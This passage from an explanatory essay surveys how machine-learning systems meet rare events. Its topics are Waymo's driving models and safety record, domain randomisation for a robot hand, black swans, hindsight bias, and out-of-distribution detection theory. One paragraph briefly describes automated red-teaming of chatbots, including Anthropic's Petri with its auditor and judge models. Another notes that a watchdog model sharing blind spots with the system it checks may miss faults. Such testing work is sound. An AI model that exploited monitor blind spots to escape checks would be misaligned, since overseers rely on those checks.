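Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, measured what size does achieve. Their models at Waymo received five seconds of traffic, with the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The prediction error L fell as a power law of the computing power C spent on training, roughly

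L = aC^(−b)

which means that each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by the same proportion. If b were 0.1, for example, the cut would be about a fifth each time. Larger models also drove better in simulated traffic.

For a given amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more of the computing for processing data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because a driving model needs a lot of data to learn the less common kinds of driving. Their curve also describes an average, which depends mostly on ordinary miles, so a model could get worse at a one-in-a-million scene without visibly changing the curve. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding rare scenarios to the training data improves a driving model more than adding random ones.

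A large fleet is a good way to find rare scenarios. If it covers 4 million miles a week, it encounters a once-in-a-million-miles event about four times a week. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter one about every 83 years. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic, which searches the company's driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better responses to each event and trains the driving model on them. The Critic checks in simulation that the new version has fixed the fault, and Waymo puts that version on the road only after a safety review.

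In a fleet, an event that is new to one car can become training data for all the others, provided that the first occurrence is survivable and the Critic detects it. The Critic may miss it because the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model and may share blind spots. Clymer and colleagues raised this common-cause problem about watchdogs.

### Randomised simulation

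Engineers can also create variety in training. The classic example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019) varied the simulation widely enough that a real hand might be just one more variation.

The method, automatic domain randomisation, starts from a single simulated world with settings measured on the real robot. Each setting, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a range that at first contains only the measured value. The program repeatedly picks one setting, fixes it at the edge of its range, draws the others at random and tests the model. It widens the range a little if the model does well enough and narrows it if the model does badly. By the end of training, gravity in the simulation varied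 between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth. The hand had practised for roughly 13,000 simulated years.

The effect was large. A vision model trained without randomisation misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and by 129° on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, the real hand averaged 2.7 successes in a row when people had set the randomisation ranges and 13.3 when the program had widened them, with the same training time. Each average comes from only ten trials.

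The control network also had a memory and adjusted to the environment it was in. In simulation, it flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice than on its first attempt. When the experimenters disabled a joint halfway through, failures jumped and then declined, though the hand never did as well as an intact one. On the real robot, they put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe, none of which had been part of training. The hand still managed several moves each time, but it was unreliable and completed the hardest scramble in only two of ten trials.

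### Scenes that no car has recorded

Older driving simulators replay recordings, so the traffic doesn't react when the car under test brakes or swerves. Some newer ones rebuild the recorded scene in three dimensions, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes these as "fundamentally constrained by their initial captured data". If the original car went straight on, the simulator has little data on the street to the right. NVIDIA explains that a generative simulator can generate the view from the car if it turned.

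In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, most of them unrelated to Waymo's cars. Further training teaches the model to produce matching camera images and lidar readings. An engineer can change a scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road and its users, or giving the car different driving commands, and the model generates what the sensors would record. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. A simulator built only from the fleet's own recordings could hardly have produced these scenes.

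### Working out the unfamiliar case

Training can't prepare a model for everything, but a model can also use general knowledge to interpret an unfamiliar situation when it arises. Waymo's cars have a fast component that combines the sensor readings and a slower one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, that relates images to general knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The car has room to drive past, but the slower model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route, even if the fleet has recorded hardly any burning vehicles.

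Waymo concedes that such models are too slow to control a car in real time and reason poorly about space, so they can only advise the fast component. There is time for advice when a fire is visible from 200 metres away, but not when a child runs into the road. When general knowledge is not enough, a system can also look for the missing information, but only if it notices that it needs help. Waymo's cars can ask a human agent to explain an unusual scene, and a lending model with access to the news could find the order that closed the restaurants.

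### Waymo's record

Driverless cars now have a long enough record to show what all these methods achieve together. Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers with the average crash rate for those areas would have had about 58 crashes involving death or serious injury over that distance. Waymo's cars had about 3, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, about 180 compared with 1,020 for human drivers.

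The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion with stricter filtering. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

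Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways. None of the cities gets much snow, and the cars have not yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so part of the cars' advantage may come from having good sensors and never being drunk or tired, rather than from broad training.

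Even so, a system that failed whenever something odd happened would be unlikely to have this record, because pedestrians step out from behind parked cars and other drivers run red lights many times in 271 million miles. The record supports the claim that broad training, along with maps and remote help, can enable cars to handle situations that are rare for one driver but common for a fleet. It is much weaker evidence about an event that none of the cars has encountered, such as one that affects a whole city at once.

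### What a simulator can contain

The main objection to this approach is that a simulator contains only what its makers or its data supplied. OpenAI's program widened the ranges automatically, but people had chosen which settings could vary. If nobody had thought of friction, training would not have varied it. Akkaya and colleagues partly anticipated this by adding disturbances from random networks to stand in for physical effects that nobody had modelled. These disturbances help with a small unknown force, but they would not produce a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

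Defenders reply that the makers supply only the parts, which a simulator can assemble into 100,000 combinations without anyone listing them. Self-play goes further because the other drivers learn too. According to *TerraZero* (2026), a driving program that practises among copies of itself meets more skilful traffic as it improves, so the encounters grow harder without anyone designing them. Gigaflow, one such system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this with different software, but the resulting drivers performed worse than Gigaflow.

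Recombination can produce scenes nobody imagined, as the reply says, but a new scene is useful for training only if it unfolds roughly as it would in reality, and current video models are bad at this. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave them pairs of nearly identical opening images that should lead to opposite outcomes. A model scored only if it got both right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On simulated scenes, no model exceeded 5.3%. A model that continues both images in the same way scores zero, which may explain the results below chance. On real scenes, the best model reached 31.3%, and larger models were barely better than smaller ones. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models generally did worse on events that chain several physical laws together, where the result of one step sets up the next, than on events that involve a single law.

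These tests used general video models, and Waymo's simulator may do better after its specialised training. A car can also learn some lessons from a simulation with inaccurate physics. It can learn to stop well short of a tornado, for example, even if the simulated wind speeds are wrong. But the simulation must be accurate when the safe action depends on a small difference, such as whether the water on a road is ten centimetres deep or fifty. Waymo itself maintains that driverless operation on real roads reveals situations that simulations may miss.

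Recombination also requires the relevant parts to be present in training. If the bank's simulator includes unemployment and used-car prices, it can combine a severe recession with a collapse in resale values, even if the two have never coincided in the bank's history. A simulator that generates only application forms can't produce that combination, however many applicants it creates.

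## The view that most black swans could have been foreseen

On the third view, most so-called black swans are grey swans. People knew that something of the kind could happen, but they understood it poorly, gave it too little weight or kept the warning to themselves. The difference matters in practice because people can investigate a danger only if someone has thought of it. When a simulator omits the factors behind a coming disaster, someone outside the team often knows about them. Governments publish unemployment rates and dealers track used-car prices, so the bank could have asked about both.

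### Bad management and buried warnings

In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (2012), Stanford engineering professor Paté-Cornell objects that industry and government have used both phrases as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk. She considers true black swans extremely rare. *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), a news article about her work, mentions the AIDS virus as one of her few examples. A perfect storm is a rare coincidence of events that have each happened before, so an analyst can estimate its probability from the probabilities of the separate events and how they depend on each other.

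The analyst lists the parts of a system, works out what each part needs to function, and adds outside events that could disable several parts at once. The analyst then estimates a probability for each combination of failures from the available evidence, including how managers train and reward staff. For the bank, the outside event might be a pandemic, which could close restaurants, suspend loan payments and depress car prices at the same time. Paté-Cornell says the designers of the Fukushima nuclear plant ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had produced waves similar to those of 2011.

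A probability built this way can rest on little more than judgement, which was Knight's worry. Paté-Cornell accepts that people may want to be more cautious when a probability has weak support. She presents the method as a guide to decisions, not a way to predict accidents.

The physicist Didier Sornette puts more of the blame on organisations. His essay *Mastering Uncertainty* describes his study with Dmitry Chernov of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters. They found that warning signs had existed but that fear of blame, bad incentives and "no bad news" cultures had suppressed them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to its seals increased sharply at lower temperatures. Managers ignored the trend and launched the shuttle at 2°C.

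Such findings are hard to interpret because the collection includes only cases that ended in disaster and leaves out organisations that had the same bad habits but better luck. Suppose the bank's risk department writes 200 memos a year, each describing a different calamity. If one of these calamities happens, investigators will find a memo that predicted it and managers who did nothing. They are less likely to ask about the other 199, or whether the bank could have afforded to act on them all.

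### Dragon-kings

Sornette also thinks that many of the largest events give some warning. Earthquakes, forest fires and daily share-price moves roughly follow power laws, in which large events belong to the same distribution as small ones. If a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop, nothing at its start sets it apart. But Sornette (2009) argues in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* that some extremes fall outside this distribution. He calls them dragon-kings, because a king's fortune can be far larger than the distribution of his subjects' wealth would suggest, and a dragon is a different kind of animal. A dragon-king has its own mechanism, usually a self-amplifying one, which may leave traces before the event.

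One of Sornette's examples is a share index that falls 10% on each of three successive days. A one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq index happens about once in four years, or on 1 trading day in 1,000. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a 1 in a billion chance and happen about once in 4 million years. Yet many markets have fallen that far in recent decades. Losses on successive days are linked, because investors imitate one another and some trading strategies sell automatically as prices drop. Statistics on single days don't capture this link. As Sornette puts it, "by cutting the mammoth in pieces, we only observe mice". When he and a colleague measured whole runs of losses, about 99% of them fitted one distribution. They could reject, at the 99.9% confidence level, the hypothesis that the few largest runs also belonged to it.

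An experiment on rats suggests when to expect such events. Researchers gave the animals a drug that strengthens the connections through which brain cells excite one another. In nine rats on lower doses, seizure sizes followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable dose, there was also a cluster of large seizures of similar size. Sornette infers that dragon-kings arise in systems whose parts are strongly linked and fairly alike.

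As a system approaches a threshold of this kind, it tends to recover more slowly from disturbances, and its parts increasingly move together. Europe's aerospace industry uses a related method on rocket pressure tanks, whose material gives off more and more sound as it nears breaking point. The evidence is weaker for markets. *Mastering Uncertainty* reports that Sornette's group warned of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of large falls in Chinese shares, but it does not count the group's false alarms. The signs also differ between systems. Fluctuations usually grow near a threshold, yet the essay says that volatility was often stable or falling before the great crashes, so watching only for larger fluctuations would have missed them.

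Some proposed dragon-kings may not exist. A few geological faults seem to produce more large earthquakes than a power law predicts, but some seismologists find that the excess disappears when they analyse the region as a whole.

*Prediction* (2010) goes too far in presenting dragon-kings as a "frontal refutal" of black swans. It treats black swans as huge events that come from the same power law as small ones, but Taleb calls such events grey swans. Dragon-kings are therefore evidence that some grey swans are easier to anticipate than a power law implies, if someone already knows which system to watch and what to measure.

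### Hindsight

Most people who call a disaster foreseeable already know that it happened, and this knowledge distorts their judgement. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students read about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were given no outcome, while others read an extra sentence that presented one of four outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

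Students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Reading a false report that the Gurkhas won also raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory, from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four stories, and in every one, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

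Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who had read no outcome rated this fact 4.3, and those who had read that the British won rated it 5.8. Like the second group, an investigator who searches old files for warning signs already knows the outcome.

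Some of the shift could be reasonable, since knowing an outcome tells people something about its causes. But in a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists failed replications in 2024 and 2025 and a successful one in 2021. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, though its size may depend on the task and the people.

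Hindsight bias makes past managers look more negligent than they were. It can also make people overconfident about what comes next, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". A partial remedy is to rely on evidence from before the event, such as the Challenger engineers' data, rather than a colleague's memory of having always been worried. In one study, people estimated the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the outcomes they believed had happened.

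### Black swans in an unchanging world

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes that black swans can arise even in a world whose rules never change, because people misperceive how likely an event is and how bad it would be. In 1961 Victor Prather rode a balloon to 113,720 feet to test a space suit. During the landing at sea he opened his helmet's faceplate to breathe fresh air, then slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line. The suit filled with water and he drowned. The planners had treated an open faceplate as a minor detail, though the danger had been there all along.

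The paper's other main case is the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Lee and colleagues say it happened within 72 hours, without any precursor, and that only investors' perception of the firm changed in that time. Sornette counts the 2008 crash among those that had clear precursors. If he is right, investors had misperceived the firm for much longer than three days.

The paper describes such errors with two functions adapted from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles. The value distortion function, u, converts a real gain or loss into the perceived one. For losses, its curve is steep near zero and then flattens, so a small loss feels worse than it is but a very large one can feel milder. The probability distortion function, w, converts real probabilities into perceived ones. It leaves 0% and 100% unchanged but shrinks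 small probabilities of loss, in some cases to zero.

An action in a given situation counts as a black swan if it meets two conditions. Write r for its true reward, which is negative for a loss, and p for the true probability that it comes up. The conditions are

r − u(r) < −C

0 < p < ε, with a perceived probability of 0

where C is a large number and ε a small one. Suppose C is 200 and ε is 2%. A loss of 1,000 that feels like a loss of 200 meets the first condition, because −1,000 − (−200) = −800. If its true probability is 1% and the agent thinks it impossible, it meets the second as well.

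The agent can buy full protection for 5 a round. This is worth buying because the true expected loss is 1% of 1,000, or 10, but the agent estimates it as 0 and refuses. Over 100 independent rounds, the loss occurs at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The agent loses 1,000 on average, while protection would have cost 500. In the other 37% of cases, the agent finishes 500 better off than one that bought protection, and may conclude that buying it was foolish.

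Correcting one of the errors may not be enough. If the agent learns that the probability is 1% but still estimates the loss at 200, it expects to lose 2 a round and keeps refusing.

People sometimes give rare losses too much weight rather than too little. In the paper's insurance example, most people would pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, which is more than the expected loss of 10. They act as if the loss were more likely or worse than it is, whereas the distortion functions in the paper's definitions imply that they would refuse to pay. Its appendix suggests why both patterns occur. Workers who have never seen an accident tend to underestimate the chance of one, while people who hear about every plane crash on the news may overestimate the danger of flying. A model that learns only from a bank's own good years would, like the workers, tend to underestimate the chance of a bad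 one.

Theorem 4, the paper's main result, involves three versions of the world: the real one, the one the agent perceives, and the one it estimates from what it perceives. With enough experience, the estimate converges on the perceived version, but the gap between the perceived version and the real one can remain however long the agent learns. Suppose an analyst deletes every loss above $20,000 from the bank's records, believing they are typing errors. The model will learn that large losses never happen, and another million records cleaned the same way will make its estimate more precise without correcting it. Sornette similarly objects to the word "outlier" because it encourages people to discard extreme events as mistakes.

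The theorem also gives a minimum size for the lasting error. Let M be the largest possible loss and B the size above which losses seem too mild by more than C. Let ε_min be the lowest probability that a black swan can have. Under certain conditions, the error in the agent's expected total reward is at least proportional to

[(M − B)ε_min − Bε] × (M − B) × C / M²

This minimum rises with C, so a worse misperception of losses guarantees a larger error. But it is informative only if the part in square brackets is positive. Take M = 1,000, ε_min = 0.8% and ε = 1%. If B is 300, the bracketed part is 5.6 − 3 = 2.6. If B is 600, it is 3.2 − 6 = −2.8, and the formula guarantees nothing. Since ε_min cannot be larger than ε, the bracketed part is positive only if the misperceived losses cover more than half of the range from 0 to M. The theorem therefore proves a lasting error only for agents that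 misperceive a wide range of losses, although the deleted records show that such an error can arise easily.

Theorem 5 addresses how long an agent is likely to go before it meets a black swan, as a guide to how often people should re-examine their assumptions. They should do so more often if black swans are more frequent or if their perception is further from reality. In the insurance example, the agent has an even chance of meeting the loss within 69 rounds. Lee and colleagues leave the method of correcting perceptions to future work.

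The paper does not establish how many black swans come from misperception. Its classification counts any black swan as arising in an unchanging world if the interval examined is short enough. Like *Position*, the paper can represent an unknown unknown only as a listed event with a mistaken probability. However, the bank can correct a probability mistakenly set to zero by checking its uncleaned records, whereas someone has to imagine an event that is missing from its list.

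### Searching for failures in advance

If many failures are foreseeable, developers should be able to find some of them before they do harm, but ordinary checks are poorly suited to this. A random sample consists mostly of routine cases, and reviewers who look only at the cases a model is unsure about will miss the ones it gets wrong with confidence.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) paid people to find mistakes that their models made with confidence. The models identified web pages where advertisers would not want to appear, such as those with adult content or hate speech. Participants submitted pages that they expected a model to misclassify, and they earned more the further the model's answer was from the truth. They found more errors than the usual methods did, including many more confident ones. Some of the errors belonged to whole categories of page that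 the model had missed.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) presents an automated way to choose which of a model's confident answers to check for mistakes. If every dog in the training photographs is black, a model may confidently label white dogs as cats, so its mistakes will share visible features. The method groups similar cases among the confident answers and has a person check a few from each group. It then concentrates on the groups where mistakes turn up, while still sampling the others.

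Sorting applicants into groups before checking them can uncover many more mistakes with the same number of checks. Suppose the bank's model rates 10,000 applicants as safe and is wrong about 200 of them, and loan officers have time to check 200. Checking at random would find about four mistakes. But suppose the applicants fall into 20 equal groups, and all the mistakes are in one group of 500 people from a town whose only factory has closed. Checking five people in each group would take 100 checks and have a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake in that town. If it did, using the other 100 checks there would find about 40 more. Sorting would not help if the mistakes were spread evenly across the groups.

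Both papers call these confident errors "unknown unknowns", even though somebody at the bank may know all about the factory.

These two methods date from the era of classifiers, which sort items into fixed categories. A chatbot or an AI agent can respond in so many ways that developers now use other models to search for failures, a practice called automated red-teaming. In an early version from 2022, one language model wrote questions for another, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Newer tools can run whole scenarios. With Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher describes a situation to test. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates the target model's tools, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. These searches tend to repeat the first attack that works, so some researchers reward the attacking model for variety.

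Road-vehicle engineers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as an intact camera that cannot see a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car stops for a pedestrian at a marked crossing | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it |
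| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd scene that nobody has considered, which the car would handle safely | Area 3: a scene that nobody has considered, in which the car would cause harm |

Engineers try to shrink area 3 (unknown hazards) by analysing the design, running varied simulations and driving on real roads. Each hazard they discover moves to area 2 (known hazards). To reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, they can then add a sensor, change the software or forbid the car to drive in those conditions.

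Nobody can measure area 3 directly. If a search finds 40 new hazards in its first month, 10 in the second and 2 in the third, there may be few hazards left to find, or the searchers may be running out of ideas. The number of failures found also does not show how often they will occur in ordinary use, because the searchers were deliberately looking for them. In an automated search, the judge may not recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm. A search that varies only a system's inputs will miss failures that come from elsewhere, such as the bank's losses when used-car prices collapse.

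## Whether a learned system can tell that it is outside what it knows

Searches for failures before release always miss some. A system could still avoid much of the harm by recognising unfamiliar cases. The bank's model only needed to detect that the owner's form was unlike the old records and pass it to a loan officer, not predict the restaurant closures. Researchers call this abstention, and it works only if the bank still has staff who can take over. It also requires a novelty detector, which scores how unusual each input is, and a threshold for deciding which inputs are too unusual for the system to handle.

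### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors reuse a classifier that engineers have already trained for its ordinary job. The classifier gives each class a raw score, f₁, f₂ and so on, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(f꜀)

The simplest detector takes the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, called the top-class confidence, and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. A photograph that gets 98% for "cat" passes, while one that gets 40% for "dog" and 35% for "cat" is flagged as possibly novel.

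A second kind of detector uses the energy score,

E = T log Σ exp(f꜀ / T)

where T is an adjustable constant. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, whereas energy also depends on their size. Raw scores of 10 and 7 give a top-class confidence of 95%, and so do raw scores of 3 and 0. With T = 1, however, their energies are 10.05 and 3.05. If familiar inputs usually produce large raw scores, the second input is probably unusual.

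Detectors can also measure how far a new input is from the training data. The last layer before a network's output turns each input into a list of numbers, called features. The detector averages the features of each class in the training data and measures the distance from the new input's features to the nearest average. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much the training features vary in each direction, so a gap of 3 counts for more where they usually vary by 1 than where they vary by 10.

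Another approach is to train a separate model to estimate p(x), the probability density of each possible input, and flag inputs whose density is low. Or engineers can train several models on the same records and look for disagreement. Two loan models that gave the restaurant owner default probabilities of 60% and 3% would reveal a problem that neither figure shows alone. One measure of this is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H(each prediction)

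where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. For the owner, this comes to 0.90 − 0.58 = 0.32 bits. If both models had predicted 31.5%, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

### What the threshold costs

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applications to the bank are novel. The detector's novelty scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 for familiar applications and 2 for novel ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both groups.

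| Flag scores above | Familiar forms flagged | Novel forms caught | Novel forms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,571 (16%) | 84 | 16 |
| 1.64 | 495 (5%) | 64 | 36 |
| 2.33 | 99 (1%) | 37 | 63 |

With the middle threshold, loan officers review 559 forms to find 64 novel ones. Moving the threshold can reduce either missed novel forms or false alarms, but only by increasing the other. To compare novelty scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The bank's detector has a high AUROC of 0.92, even though at the middle threshold it misses 36 of the 100 novel forms and raises 495 false alarms.

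How well a detector recognizes unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on what those inputs are. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors, mostly variations on confidence, energy and distance, on image classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With the most accurate classifier, the best detector for each test set missed 1.2% of images in a set of unfamiliar plants, 17% in a carefully cleaned general set, and 65% of the 655 images that the researchers had collected themselves. Those 655 were mislabeled images from ImageNet's own test set, including one of a Denison barb, a fish, that had been labeled an electric ray.

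A detector can also detect one kind of novelty well and miss most of another. In *RankOOD* (2025), a distance-based detector for a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle missed 1.3% of handwritten digits but 94% of photographs of places. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), which studies classifiers trained on a single kind of image, another detector missed 1.09% of novel images of other kinds but 81.21% of those of the same kind. The bank should therefore be cautious about any detector's test results, since it cannot test for a kind of novelty that nobody has thought of.

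### Confidence far from the data

Top-class confidence can be highest where a model has least reason for it. In a model with two outcomes, a score z becomes a probability through

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a very simple loan model gives each applicant a repayment score of 0.05 for every $1,000 of income. Someone who earns $60,000 scores 3, which gives a 95% probability of repayment. If a clerk types an extra zero, the income becomes $600,000 and the score becomes 30. The model's estimate is then within about one part in ten trillion of 100%, even though the records it learned from may include nobody who earned close to $600,000.

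Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network has the same fault. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Networks of such units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. Each class score then changes at a constant rate, so the score with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin.

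The theorem states that for almost every x, and for every ε > 0 however small, there is an α and a class k such that

pₖ(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and that this confidence approaches 1 as α grows. It requires that no region gives two classes exactly the same slopes, a condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help because the leading class still pulls ahead, only more slowly. A rule that rejects low-confidence cases does not help either, since these inputs produce high confidence.

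Some networks avoid high confidence far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, the influence of each training example fades to nothing with distance, so every class gets about the same probability when an input is far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that confidence in the original classes cannot then become arbitrarily high. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on images of random noise, which also lowered the networks' confidence on unrelated photographs.

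The theorem covers only inputs that can grow without limit, as an income can in principle. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. It also doesn't explain the restaurant owner's case, in which every number on the form is ordinary and only the combination is strange.

### When foreign images look more likely

A model of the density p(x) can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than new images like those it was trained on, even though estimating density seems a more direct solution because anything unlike the training data should get low values. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image, new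 photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers.

Three quite different types of density model, trained on images of animals and vehicles, gave a higher likelihood to images of house numbers. A model trained on house numbers instead gave the animals and vehicles a lower likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained the gap, for one simplified type of model, by the averages and variances of the two sets of images.

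An unusual outcome can be more probable than any single typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But so many sequences have about 60 heads that nearly every real series of tosses is one of them, and 100 heads in a row would be a good reason to doubt that the coin lands heads only 60% of the time.

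Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that even a perfect estimate of p(x) is only half of what a detector needs. The probability that an input is novel depends on the ratio

p(x | novel) / p(x)

and the familiar data contain no information about the top half. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones a bell curve centred on 2, with the same spread. A perfect density model gives 2 and −2 the same density, although 2 is much more likely to be novel. A model wrongly centred far to the left fits the familiar data terribly but ranks the inputs as well as any model could. Someone would have to know where the novel inputs lie before choosing that model.

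### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what any detector could achieve. In their setting, a method learns from n familiar examples and never sees a novel one. Its total error, or risk, is

R = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs, R_out is its error on novel ones, and α is the weight of the novel inputs. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, some method's expected risk approaches the lowest that its family of rules allows, for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.

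The training data do not reveal α, so one rule has to work for any value of it. That requires

min R = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

In other words, a single rule must be about as good on familiar inputs as the best rule for those alone, and likewise on novel inputs. This fails if the two kinds overlap. Suppose a form shows ten good years and no income last month. It could be a novel case, from an owner whose restaurant the government has closed, or a familiar one, from an owner who shut for repairs, as a few in the old records did. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar forms, and one that rejects everything makes none on novel forms, so both minima on the right can be zero. But no single rule can avoid mistakes on both, because it must treat identical forms the same way.

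It follows that no method can learn to detect novelty across all possible combinations of data, except in the trivial case where every rule in its family draws the line in the same place. The other results depend on further conditions:

| Conditions | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| No overlap, but no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept, and a family of rules with limited flexibility in which some rule can flag any given input | No |
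| No overlap, a finite number of possible inputs, and a large enough network | Yes |
| A minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs, a bounded range of inputs, and familiar classes that are themselves learnable | Yes, for example by measuring distance to the nearest training examples |
| Bounded inputs, a finite number of possible sources of familiar data, and one rule that is nearly the best on both familiar and novel data from each | Yes |

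Limited flexibility usually makes ordinary learning possible, but surprisingly it is not enough here. Digital photographs satisfy the condition for the finite case, but there are so many possible photographs that a guarantee that requires unlimited data is of little practical use. The minimum-distance result matches the experiments better, since detectors did well on handwritten digits and badly on novelties that resembled the training classes. Fang and colleagues leave open whether detectors can learn to recognise such close novelties. In their longer journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar limits for AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing one.

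Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" because detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary between problems. Detection can therefore be learned in more cases, but the bank might not know whether its 200,000 records were enough.

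### The wrong questions

Li and colleagues think that better formulas cannot fix detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features that tell them apart, but its training doesn't push it to learn features that distinguish an aeroplane from either. If the aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence. Distance detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is between its labels, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution from the training data.

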